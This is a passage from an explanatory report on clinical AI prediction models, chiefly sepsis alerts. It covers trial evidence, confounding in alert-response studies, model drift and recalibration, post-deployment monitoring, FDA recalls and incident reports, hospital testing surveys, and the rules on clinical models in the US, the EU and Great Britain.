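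Patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse responded to the alert by saying she would notify the doctor immediately. This is consistent with the model working by prompting nurses to act. But nurses may have chosen that response for the most obviously ill patients, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with sepsis alerts. Most of the earlier evidence for such systems came from before-and-after studies, according to Tarabichi. Pooling studies that share a bias makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

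### Prompt and slow responses to TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied the 6,877 sepsis patients whose alert came before antibiotics. Taj and colleagues report that mortality, after adjustment for other differences, was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

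Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study measures the outcomes associated with a prompt response. It has no control group to show what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed the clearest cases first.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have typical signs of sepsis and 12% of them die. Another 1,000 have confusing signs and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of alerts in the first group and 40% in the second, and confirming an alert has no effect on survival.

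| | Typical signs | Confusing signs | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 800 patients, 96 deaths | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 14.7% |
| Confirmed later or never | 200 patients, 24 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths | 18.0% |

In this example, prompt confirmation appears to reduce mortality by 3.3 points, the same as in the real study, although it had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences in the patients' condition, but that would remove the bias only if the records showed how confusing each case was. How busy the ward was and how attentive its staff were could also affect the comparison. If clinicians responded fastest to the patients closest to death, the bias might instead hide a benefit.

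Reviews sometimes omit this distinction. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) says that one system "reduced time to antibiotics" by about 1.8 hours when staff dealt with alerts promptly. But clinicians who respond promptly to alerts are likely to give antibiotics promptly even without a model. Hiding alerts at random, as MetroHealth did, would show whether the alerts themselves led to faster treatment.

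### Does a more accurate model help patients more?

The randomised trials provide little evidence that more accurate models benefit patients more. Ranking the models by accuracy would have predicted the trial results badly. However, the trials took place in different hospitals and measured accuracy in different ways, so they cannot establish how benefit varies with accuracy.

| Alert | Accuracy | Randomised result |
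|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | AUROC 0.63 in Michigan, 0.76–0.83 according to Epic | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner, more days out of hospital |
| Thai sepsis model | AUROC 0.93 | Antibiotics four minutes sooner |
| Kidney injury rule | 99.8% of alerts correct | No benefit overall, more deaths at two hospitals |

An alert helps only if it correctly identifies a patient with the condition, staff are not already treating the condition, they respond to the alert, and their response does some good. The average benefit per alert is roughly the chance that the first three are all true multiplied by how much the response helps.

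In the Michigan figures for version 1, about 121 of every 1,000 patients flagged had sepsis, and only 26 of those had not received prompt antibiotics. If staff acted on half the alerts, they would reach 13 of the 26. If earlier treatment saved one in 25 of these patients, the alerts would prevent about one death for every 2,000 patients flagged. Doubling the positive predictive value would double the benefit, but so would getting staff to act on every alert, which is closer to what MetroHealth's pharmacists achieved. For the kidney alert, earlier treatment had almost no benefit, so perfect accuracy could not have helped.

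Accuracy matters more when the response to an alert is dangerous. MetroHealth could tolerate false alerts because a pharmacist checked the record before anyone gave a drug. If each alert had led straight to antibiotics, nearly three-quarters of flagged patients with a suspected infection would have been treated because of a false alert, by the hospital's own measure of serious illness. A more accurate model also saves staff time, which a trial may not record as a benefit to patients.

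### What trials can miss

A trial large enough to detect faster treatment may be far too small to detect rare harms. MetroHealth reviewed records without knowing which group each patient was in and found no unexpected harm. *C. difficile* infection, a bowel disease that antibiotics can cause, was no more common with the alert. But if a harm occurs in none of 285 patients, its true rate could still be about 1%, which might mean dozens of injured patients a year at a busy emergency department.

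Some harms do not appear in the results. The Thai trial and the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER measured results only in patients with sepsis, which leaves out people without sepsis who received unnecessary antibiotics. When researchers randomise patients instead of staff, the same doctors treat both groups. If the alerts change a doctor's attention or skill, that change will affect both groups, so comparing them will not show it.

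A trial's result may not apply at other hospitals. Wilson and colleagues used the same alert and protocol at all six hospitals, yet saw signs of opposite effects at different hospitals. MetroHealth's trial took place in one emergency department with pharmacists available to respond, so a hospital that sends the same alerts to its ward nurses would be using a different intervention.

The product may also change after the trial. None of the nine studies that Taj and colleagues found tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Version 2 is more accurate, which is a reason to expect at least as much benefit in the same workflow, but the Thai trial shows that better accuracy may add little benefit. MetroHealth ran its trial in four months, after about 15 months of simulation and planning. A hospital that has built software to hide alerts at random could reuse it for a new trial whenever the model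 changes.

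## Monitoring of models in use

A trial covers a few months, but a hospital may use a model for years afterwards, and the model can lose accuracy as patients, tests and record-keeping change. Some models are less accurate as soon as hospitals start using them, because live records are less complete than the archived ones researchers used for testing.

### Archived and live records

In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) built two models for University College London Hospitals to forecast how many patients having planned surgery would need an intensive care bed. The smaller model used 31 routine items, such as age, planned length of the operation and blood results. The larger one used 38, including answers from the booking form and the assessment before surgery.

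The larger model did better on archived cases. The researchers then ran both models silently on live data for three weeks. The booking and assessment fields were 85–95% complete in the archive but only 45–55% complete in the live records, which suggests that staff often filled them in too late for a forecast to use them. The table gives results for predictions made one day before surgery, and the bed figures are for the largest of the three sites.

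| | Archive | Live |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, smaller model | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| AUROC, larger model | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Typical daily error in beds, smaller model | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Typical daily error in beds, larger model | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Typical daily error in beds, existing booking system | 0.96 | 1.64 |

The hospital would have kept its booking system if it had tested the models only on archived data. The smaller model beat the booking system at two sites when tested on live data, although the booking system remained best at the third. The live test included only 81 intensive care admissions, so the differences between the models are uncertain. A smaller share of patients also needed intensive care than in the archive (11.4% against 16.5%), which may account for some of the change in results. Gradual drift is a less likely explanation, because both models had performed steadily over eight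 months of archived data.

A model at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital predicted whether children with heart disease would stay longer than three days. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy of 88% on test records and 78% during six months of silent running. The share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%, although the researchers call the two results consistent.

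### How models drift

The sharpest measured change came with COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems. It used a cut-off of 6 and counted each patient at most once a day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
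| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That explains part of the rise in the last column. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43% from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so many of the extra ones may have correctly identified very ill patients. Even those alerts could have prompted the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial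 infections.

Other models deteriorate slowly. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes a sepsis model tested on intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The model was trained on data from 2008 to 2010, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 at the start to below 0.60 by the end of 2015. The article attributes the decline to changes in the inputs, particularly the hospital's switch to a new version of the international diagnosis codes.

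Definitions can also change. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. They also describe how a more sensitive test can move patients between stages of cancer. If a new scanner finds small secondary tumours in patients whom doctors would previously have classed as early-stage, those patients join the late-stage group. Survival can then improve in both groups although nobody's health has changed, and a model that uses the stage as an input will overestimate the risk in both.

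### Recalibrating a malnutrition model

Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York use a model called MUST-Plus to find malnourished patients and refer them to dietitians. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's predictions with dietitians' assessments. The model distinguished malnourished patients from others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but predicted and observed risk differed by an average of 19 percentage points, mostly because the model overestimated risk. The patients may have changed since the developers built the model, or the model may have been miscalibrated from the start.

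The researchers corrected the predictions with logistic recalibration, which fits two numbers, a and b, to the outcomes of recent patients:

log-odds of corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk

Before recalibration, the calibration intercept, a, was −1.17, so a predicted risk of 50%, which has log-odds of zero, corresponded to a real risk of about 24%. On later patients, recalibration reduced the average gap between predicted and real risk from 19 percentage points to one.

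Recalibration also reduced sensitivity from 75% to 35%, while specificity rose from 74% to 93%. Of every 1,000 malnourished patients, the model would miss 650 instead of 250, probably because recalibration lowered the predicted risks but the cut-off stayed the same. Logistic recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, so a hospital can recover the old sensitivity by lowering the cut-off. For example, if the old cut-off had been 50%, the equivalent after recalibration would be about 24%. Anyone who recalibrates a model therefore has to reconsider the cut-off too.

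The effect on women shows why a hospital should check several measures in each group. Before recalibration, the average gap was 24 percentage points for women and 15 for men. Afterwards it was one or two points for both, but sensitivity among women had fallen to 27%.

### Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

Checking calibration requires outcomes, which may take weeks to arrive. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a method that needs only the model's output. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. A statistical test checked whether the model's recent scores differed from its scores for earlier patients by more than chance would explain. In a simulation of live use, the test examined a moving 14-day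 window.

The method found no shift when two of the hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one. At another hospital, it found shifts when the number of tests for two other blood markers changed. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. So a change in how often doctors order a test can matter more than a change in the test itself. The method found no shift over the pandemic as a whole but found one in April 2020, during the first wave, so a hospital that averages over long periods could miss a short disruption.

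Subasri and colleagues then simulated retraining the model whenever the method found a shift. Updating every 120 days with the previous 60 days of data worked best, while longer training made the model lose what it had learned earlier. They report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic over leaving the model unchanged. This figure is hard to believe, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less. It scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the groups of diagnoses for which they give results. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, repeats the figure without qualification. Updating probably helped, but the study is poor evidence of how much.

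### A monitoring routine

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) argues that hospitals should test models on their own patients repeatedly instead of relying on a test done elsewhere. A silent trial before launch can supply the reference values. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using it to measure calibration, net benefit, accuracy in each group of patients and the number of alerts to expect. The hospital can then track several things, each of which has a blind spot:

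| What the hospital tracks | When a change shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values, units and averages of the inputs | Within days | A new relationship between the inputs and the disease |
| Distribution of scores and number of alerts | Within days | Whether patients are sicker or the model is faulty |
| How often staff follow the alerts | Within days | Whether staff agree for good reasons or rely on the model too much |
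| Calibration, sensitivity and positive predictive value | Once outcomes are known | Outcomes that staff prevented |
| The same measures in each group of patients | Often after months or years | Changes in groups with few cases |

When an outcome takes a long time to observe, checking a model's predictions against an earlier outcome can reveal problems sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model for 30-day survival could also check how well it predicts survival to day five.

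#### Setting limits

Next, the hospital decides how large a change must be before somebody investigates. Factories set this threshold with control charts, which show the normal range of a measurement. Suppose the hospital admits 400 patients a fortnight and the model normally flags 46 of them (11.5%). With only chance variation, the number would fall outside the range of 27 to 65 in about one fortnight in 370. A doubling to 92, similar to the rise during COVID-19, would stand out immediately.

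Narrower limits detect smaller changes but cause more false alarms. If the hospital tracks 20 unrelated measures with limits this wide, it can expect a false alarm about every eight months. If it narrows the limits by a third, it can expect one about every two weeks, and its engineers could develop alert fatigue too.

Accuracy is harder to track because there are fewer cases. The invented hospital has about 25 sepsis cases a month, so a true sensitivity of 60% could appear as low as 40% or as high as 80% in any one month. A real fall to 50% would take much longer to detect.

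Some monitoring plans use fixed limits. In an example from *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical models, staff review calibration and the AUROC of each group every quarter. They must validate the model again if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the disease rate shifts by more than 10%. The calibration check is essential because MUST-Plus would have easily passed the AUROC limit.

#### Investigating and choosing a remedy

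An unusual monitoring result can have more than one possible cause, and correcting for the wrong one can make predictions worse. Suppose a model correctly gives younger patients a 5% risk and older patients 15%. If the share of older patients rises from 50% to 80%, the overall disease rate rises from 10% to 13%. The model already accounts for this because it gives more patients the higher risk. An engineer who saw only the higher disease rate might raise every prediction to match, and older patients would then get a risk of about 19% instead of the correct 15%. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research by Roschewitz and colleagues in which this kind of mistake worsened calibration.

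If the investigation finds a broken data feed or a change of units, engineers should repair it and leave the model unchanged. If the model still ranks patients well but the risks it predicts are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. If it has begun to rank patients badly, it needs retraining and then another silent trial. Staff also need a quick way to switch off the alerts while they investigate, as Michigan did. They should tell clinicians when they do, since some may rely on the alerts.

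### When staff act on the alerts

Routine monitoring is difficult because prevented outcomes distort a model's accuracy figures, as the theory of feedback predicts. Suppose the invented hospital uses a model to predict deterioration. The model flags 1,150 of 10,000 patients, and 180 of those flagged would deteriorate if staff did not respond. In the second column of the table, staff prevent half of these 180 cases. In the third column, the model has become worse and staff have stopped responding to it.

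| | No response to alerts | Good model, staff prevent half | Worse model, staff ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 180 | 90 | 120 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 120 | 120 | 180 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 40% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 15.7% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

A committee that tracked positive predictive value would see it fall alarmingly when the alerts began to help patients, and appear to improve when the model failed and 90 more patients deteriorated. For sepsis, alerts can also raise positive predictive value, since they can lead to more patients meeting the Sepsis-3 definition.

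Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. They first estimate how many outcomes the model prevented, from the increase in treatment after launch and the effect of that treatment. If alerts led staff to treat 600 more patients, and treatment reduced each patient's risk by an average of 15 percentage points, they prevented 90 cases. The true figures for the second column are then:

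positive predictive value = (90 + 90)/1,150 = 15.7%

sensitivity = 1 − 120/(210 + 90) = 60%

The last row of the table needs no correction as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. However, that row changes very little when the disease is rare.

In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. The correction method depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which hospital records may be too incomplete to provide. It also allows only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a score that a computer recalculates every 15 minutes.

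A simpler method is to measure accuracy only among untreated patients. Feng (2022) warns that this can cause false alarms, because untreated patients mostly have low scores and the mix of untreated patients changes with clinicians' trust in the model.

#### Withholding some alerts

The most direct solution is to withhold a random share of alerts, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose with their holdout groups. A silent period before launch gives similar information, but only about that period. Random withholding can continue as long as the hospital uses the model, and it also shows whether the alerts still improve care.

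Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a model and it becomes part of standard care, withholding its output may endanger patients or unfairly deprive them of attention. The objection is strong if a trial has shown that the alerts save lives. But for many models, nobody knows whether the alerts help, and in Wilson and colleagues' kidney trial, patients at two hospitals were more likely to die when doctors saw the alert. Patients also still receive ordinary care when the hospital withholds their alerts.

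Withholding more alerts makes the estimate of a model's performance more precise but leaves more patients with sepsis without an alert. If the invented hospital withheld 5% of its 1,150 yearly sepsis alerts, it would have 58 patients from whom to estimate a positive predictive value of 15.7%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Withholding 20% would reduce the margin to about five points, but 36 patients with sepsis would go without an alert. If staff were already treating most of them, as in Michigan, an alert could have led to earlier treatment for about eight. A large hospital group could get the same precision by withholding a much smaller share, and any hospital could still send alerts for patients with the highest scores.

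### Recalls

Hospital monitoring and national databases both provide information about failures. In the United States, manufacturers recall faulty devices under the supervision of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which does not require a prospective test on patients. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models in health care had a plan for surveillance after launch.

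*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%). These devices had 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

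A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the link between lacking a clinical study and being recalled is weaker. It examined 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of approval. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one, but the rate also differed by device type, at 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely.

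Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A manufacturer can recall a device only after somebody finds a fault, so an untested device that nobody monitors may have no recalls even if it is faulty. In Ren and colleagues' study, the most common problems reported for the recalled devices concerned how people used them. Testing the software alone would probably not have revealed these problems.

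### Incident reports and the harm they miss

The FDA also collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 AI devices and linked them to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most reports involved a blood glucose monitor or a system for identifying microbes. Babic and colleagues caution that these products may simply have had more users or more conscientious manufacturers. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the number of reports without knowing how often people use a device.

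None of the reports stated where the event took place, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports recorded deaths, but the text of neither indicated that the device was responsible. The form's categories suit a broken machine better than a model that has drifted or works poorly for one group of patients.

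The small number of reports is weak evidence that AI devices rarely cause harm. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that a hospital that does notice one has no obvious way to tell others. The databases also leave out many models that hospitals run on their own records, because these models are not registered as medical devices. More than three-quarters of the devices in Ren and colleagues' study were for radiology. The pause in Michigan's sepsis alerts was one hospital's decision rather than a recall.

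A missed diagnosis is especially hard to trace to a model because a low score produces no alert. If the sensitivity of the invented hospital's sepsis model fell from 60% to 50%, it would miss 30 more patients a year. The doctors treating each of them would see a difficult case that they had recognised late, and would have little reason to look up the model's score.

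## Surveys and rules on who checks a model

If a sepsis model begins to miss more patients, people will notice only if someone is checking its performance. The hospital, the company that supplied the model or a regulator could do this. Surveys give a rough estimate of how many American hospitals check their models, and the law determines which hospitals must.

### How many hospitals test their models

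Nong and colleagues (2025) published national figures in *Health Affairs* from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey that 2,425 acute-care hospitals answered. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 79% had models from the company that made their record system, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own health system's patients, and 44% had tested them for bias.

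The federal office for health technology (ASTP, 2025) analysed the same survey and its 2024 successor, and found that the share of hospitals using predictive models rose from 66% to 71%. The table covers only hospitals that used these models.

| Hospitals that checked their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
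| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after launch, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |

A report could therefore cite the 2023 survey as showing that either 61% or 80% of hospitals test models for accuracy. Nong's figures probably count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, since they are close to the figures for that group. The main change in 2024 was that hospitals already doing some testing tested more of their models.

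Poorer hospitals are less likely to have models and less likely to test the ones they have. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals and 50% of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals serving deprived areas were less likely to use models, so their patients are less likely to be harmed by a faulty model or helped by a good one.

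A hospital that reports testing a model for accuracy may have run a six-month silent trial or calculated a single AUROC. An AUROC alone would have missed the poor calibration of Mount Sinai's malnutrition model. The survey did not collect test results or what hospitals did about poor results. A large hospital system may also test a model on patients pooled from all its hospitals, so a small rural hospital in the system could truthfully report a test in which few of the patients were its own.

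The chief information officer usually answered the survey for the hospital. In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy testing and 21% about bias testing. Another 82% reported at least some accuracy testing, which leaves only about 3% that said they had done none. ASTP received answers from only about half of the hospitals it approached, and weighted them to represent the rest. The figures are best read as an upper limit on how many hospitals test their models well.

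### When American law treats a model as a medical device

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions in 2016. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain the four conditions that such software must meet:

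- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns from equipment such as a continuous monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her.
- It gives her enough of the basis for a recommendation that she does not rely mainly on the software.

A sepsis model easily meets the second condition. It probably meets the first if it uses vital signs that nurses record from time to time, but not if it uses a continuous feed from a bedside monitor. The third and fourth conditions are harder to meet. In 2022 the FDA wrote that any risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition, which made nearly every model of this kind a device.

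The FDA removed that statement when it revised its guidance in January 2026. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against certain risk scores, even though they may still be devices. One example is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the manufacturer would need the FDA's authorisation before selling it. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not said where it sets the cutoff between these two cases.

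Sepsis models are regulated because they predict the next few hours. In the revised examples, software for urgent decisions fails the third and fourth conditions because a clinician in a hurry cannot review its reasoning. CITI Program, a training organisation, lists sepsis alerts among the functions the FDA clearly treats as devices.

Hospitals use many models that the FDA has never reviewed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes that many decision-support tools inside record systems fall outside device review. The FDA's guidance gives its interpretation of the law and does not bind vendors. A vendor could argue that its score only prompts a nurse to look at the patient and that she can see the inputs behind it. Unless the FDA acts or a court rules on the question, whether anyone reviews a product depends largely on the vendor's own view of it.

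Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 revision matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes it as a helpful clarification that keeps most existing policies. Gonzalez and Newberger see larger changes, which the FDA made without asking for public comment. They think the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Covington's reading fits sepsis alerts better, since these were devices under the old guidance and still are under the new one. The revision matters more for models that predict disease months or years ahead.

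#### Changing a device after approval

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation to change an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This would slow regular retraining. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

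The FDA's guidance allows a predetermined change control plan to cover versions of a model adapted to individual hospitals. A vendor could therefore get advance approval for a sepsis model that each hospital retrains, provided the plan sets out the data, the tests and the results required before a new version goes live. Such a plan would make local testing compulsory for the hospitals that retrain the model, but a vendor that treats its model as exempt from FDA review does not need to write one.

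### The disclosure duty that ends on 28 December 2026

A second set of American rules applies to the record system rather than the model. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which analysed the hospital surveys under another name, certifies record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. According to the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals had it in 2021.

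Since January 2025, vendors of certified software that supply a predictive model have had to give the hospital 31 items of information about it. *Decision support interventions* (2024), the official guide to the rule, lists the items, which include who paid for the model, which patients it is meant for, which patients were in the training data, its known risks and how well it performed. Vendors must also analyse and reduce risks to the model's validity, reliability, fairness and safety.

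The rule requires vendors to disclose their tests, and a vendor that has not done a test can say so. The software may list information as unavailable for 11 of the 31 items, including every item about validation on outside data, accuracy in the hospital's own data and effects on patients' outcomes. A vendor could therefore comply even if it had tested its sepsis model only on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The missing entries would still help a hospital committee see which tests to ask for or do itself.

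ONC has withdrawn both duties in a rule known as HTI-5, which also removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* reports that ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 28 December. Vendors still have to comply with both duties until then. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) notes that federal certification will also no longer cover how vendors monitor drift.

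ONC's reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, are that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The original rule had also cited two executive orders on bias and AI risk, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several changes in HTI-5. The government estimates that the whole rule, most of which does not concern prediction models, would save $1.55 billion.

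A large majority of those who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some argued that the information was mainly for hospitals' purchasing and safety teams, so it did not matter whether doctors opened it. *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022), an older study based on interviews with 46 clinicians, managers and developers at one academic centre, supports their argument. Clinicians wanted to know whether a model had been validated on patients like theirs, but those who did not build models said they lacked the time and knowledge to judge the statistics. They preferred to rely on institutions they trusted, and those institutions need the details.

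ONC's argument that other regulators cover the risk is weaker. The FDA does not review models that vendors treat as exempt, and the discrimination rule does not cover a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone. But there is little evidence that disclosure led to safer care. The disclosure requirement took effect after the 2024 hospital survey, so the rise in testing between 2023 and 2024 came before it.

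### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every American hospital. Since May 2025, a 2024 regulation has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

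The Epic Sepsis Model uses age, so a hospital has to consider it. At Tufts, version 2 missed a larger share of sepsis cases among young patients than among old ones. A hospital could find this difference only by testing each group. But the regulation does not specify a test, and a hospital might argue that reading the vendor's documents was a reasonable effort, though the vendor may have fewer documents to offer after December.

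The search for tools that use race as an input would also have missed the spending model that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model, but a hospital that checked only the inputs would have no reason to suspect it.

### The European Union

European device law has no exemption like the American one for software that helps clinicians decide. The Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and in class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A literal reading puts a sepsis predictor in class III.

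For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. The manufacturer must produce a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence once hospitals use it. Some software sold under the older, looser directives can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028 if the manufacturer does not change it significantly. A hospital may build a model for its own use without a notified body, but it must document the model's safety and explain why no product on the market would meet its needs.

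The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI that needs a notified body's assessment under device law. Developers of these "high-risk" systems must examine their training data for bias, keep technical records, state the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act mentions automation bias by name. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. They must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant.

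Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to 2 August 2028. Either way, the duties do not yet apply to a sepsis predictor in December 2026. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements and regulate them mostly through device law.

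Neither law expressly requires each hospital to measure a model's accuracy on its own patients before using it. The AI Act comes closest because it requires developers to take account of the setting where the system will be used, but a vendor could meet that requirement with data from a few similar hospitals.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on the EU's former directives. Much diagnostic software can be placed in class I, where the manufacturer itself declares that the product complies and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA has said it intends to move riskier software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents.

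In England's National Health Service, a safety standard called DCB0160 also requires any organisation that installs health software, such as a hospital, to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a case for why the remaining risk is acceptable. For a sepsis predictor, missed cases and excessive alerts would be obvious hazards to log. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy or require a silent trial, so a hospital could complete the paperwork using the vendor's figures. But a named clinician has to sign the paperwork, and so has a reason to ask where those figures came from.

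### One sepsis model under three sets of rules

The table applies the rules to a sepsis predictor that a vendor supplies inside a record system.

| Check | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review before sale | Compulsory on the FDA's reading, absent if the vendor treats the model as exempt | Compulsory | Depends on the class |
| Vendor tells the hospital how it tested the model | Compulsory until 28 December 2026, then up to the contract unless the model is a regulated device | Compulsory in outline | Compulsory in outline |
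| Hospital assesses the risks of installing it | Voluntary, apart from discrimination | Limited duties once the AI Act applies | Compulsory in the English NHS |
| Hospital tests accuracy on its own patients | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Vendor monitors the model in use | Limited duties if it is a regulated device, otherwise voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Hospital looks for unequal effects | Reasonable efforts compulsory | General equality law | General duty on public bodies |

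In every place in the table, a hospital can start using a sepsis model without first comparing any of the model's scores with outcomes among its own patients (fourth row). The rules differ mainly in what the vendor must prove beforehand, and the difference is greatest for an American model that the vendor considers exempt.

### Standards for reporting and judging studies

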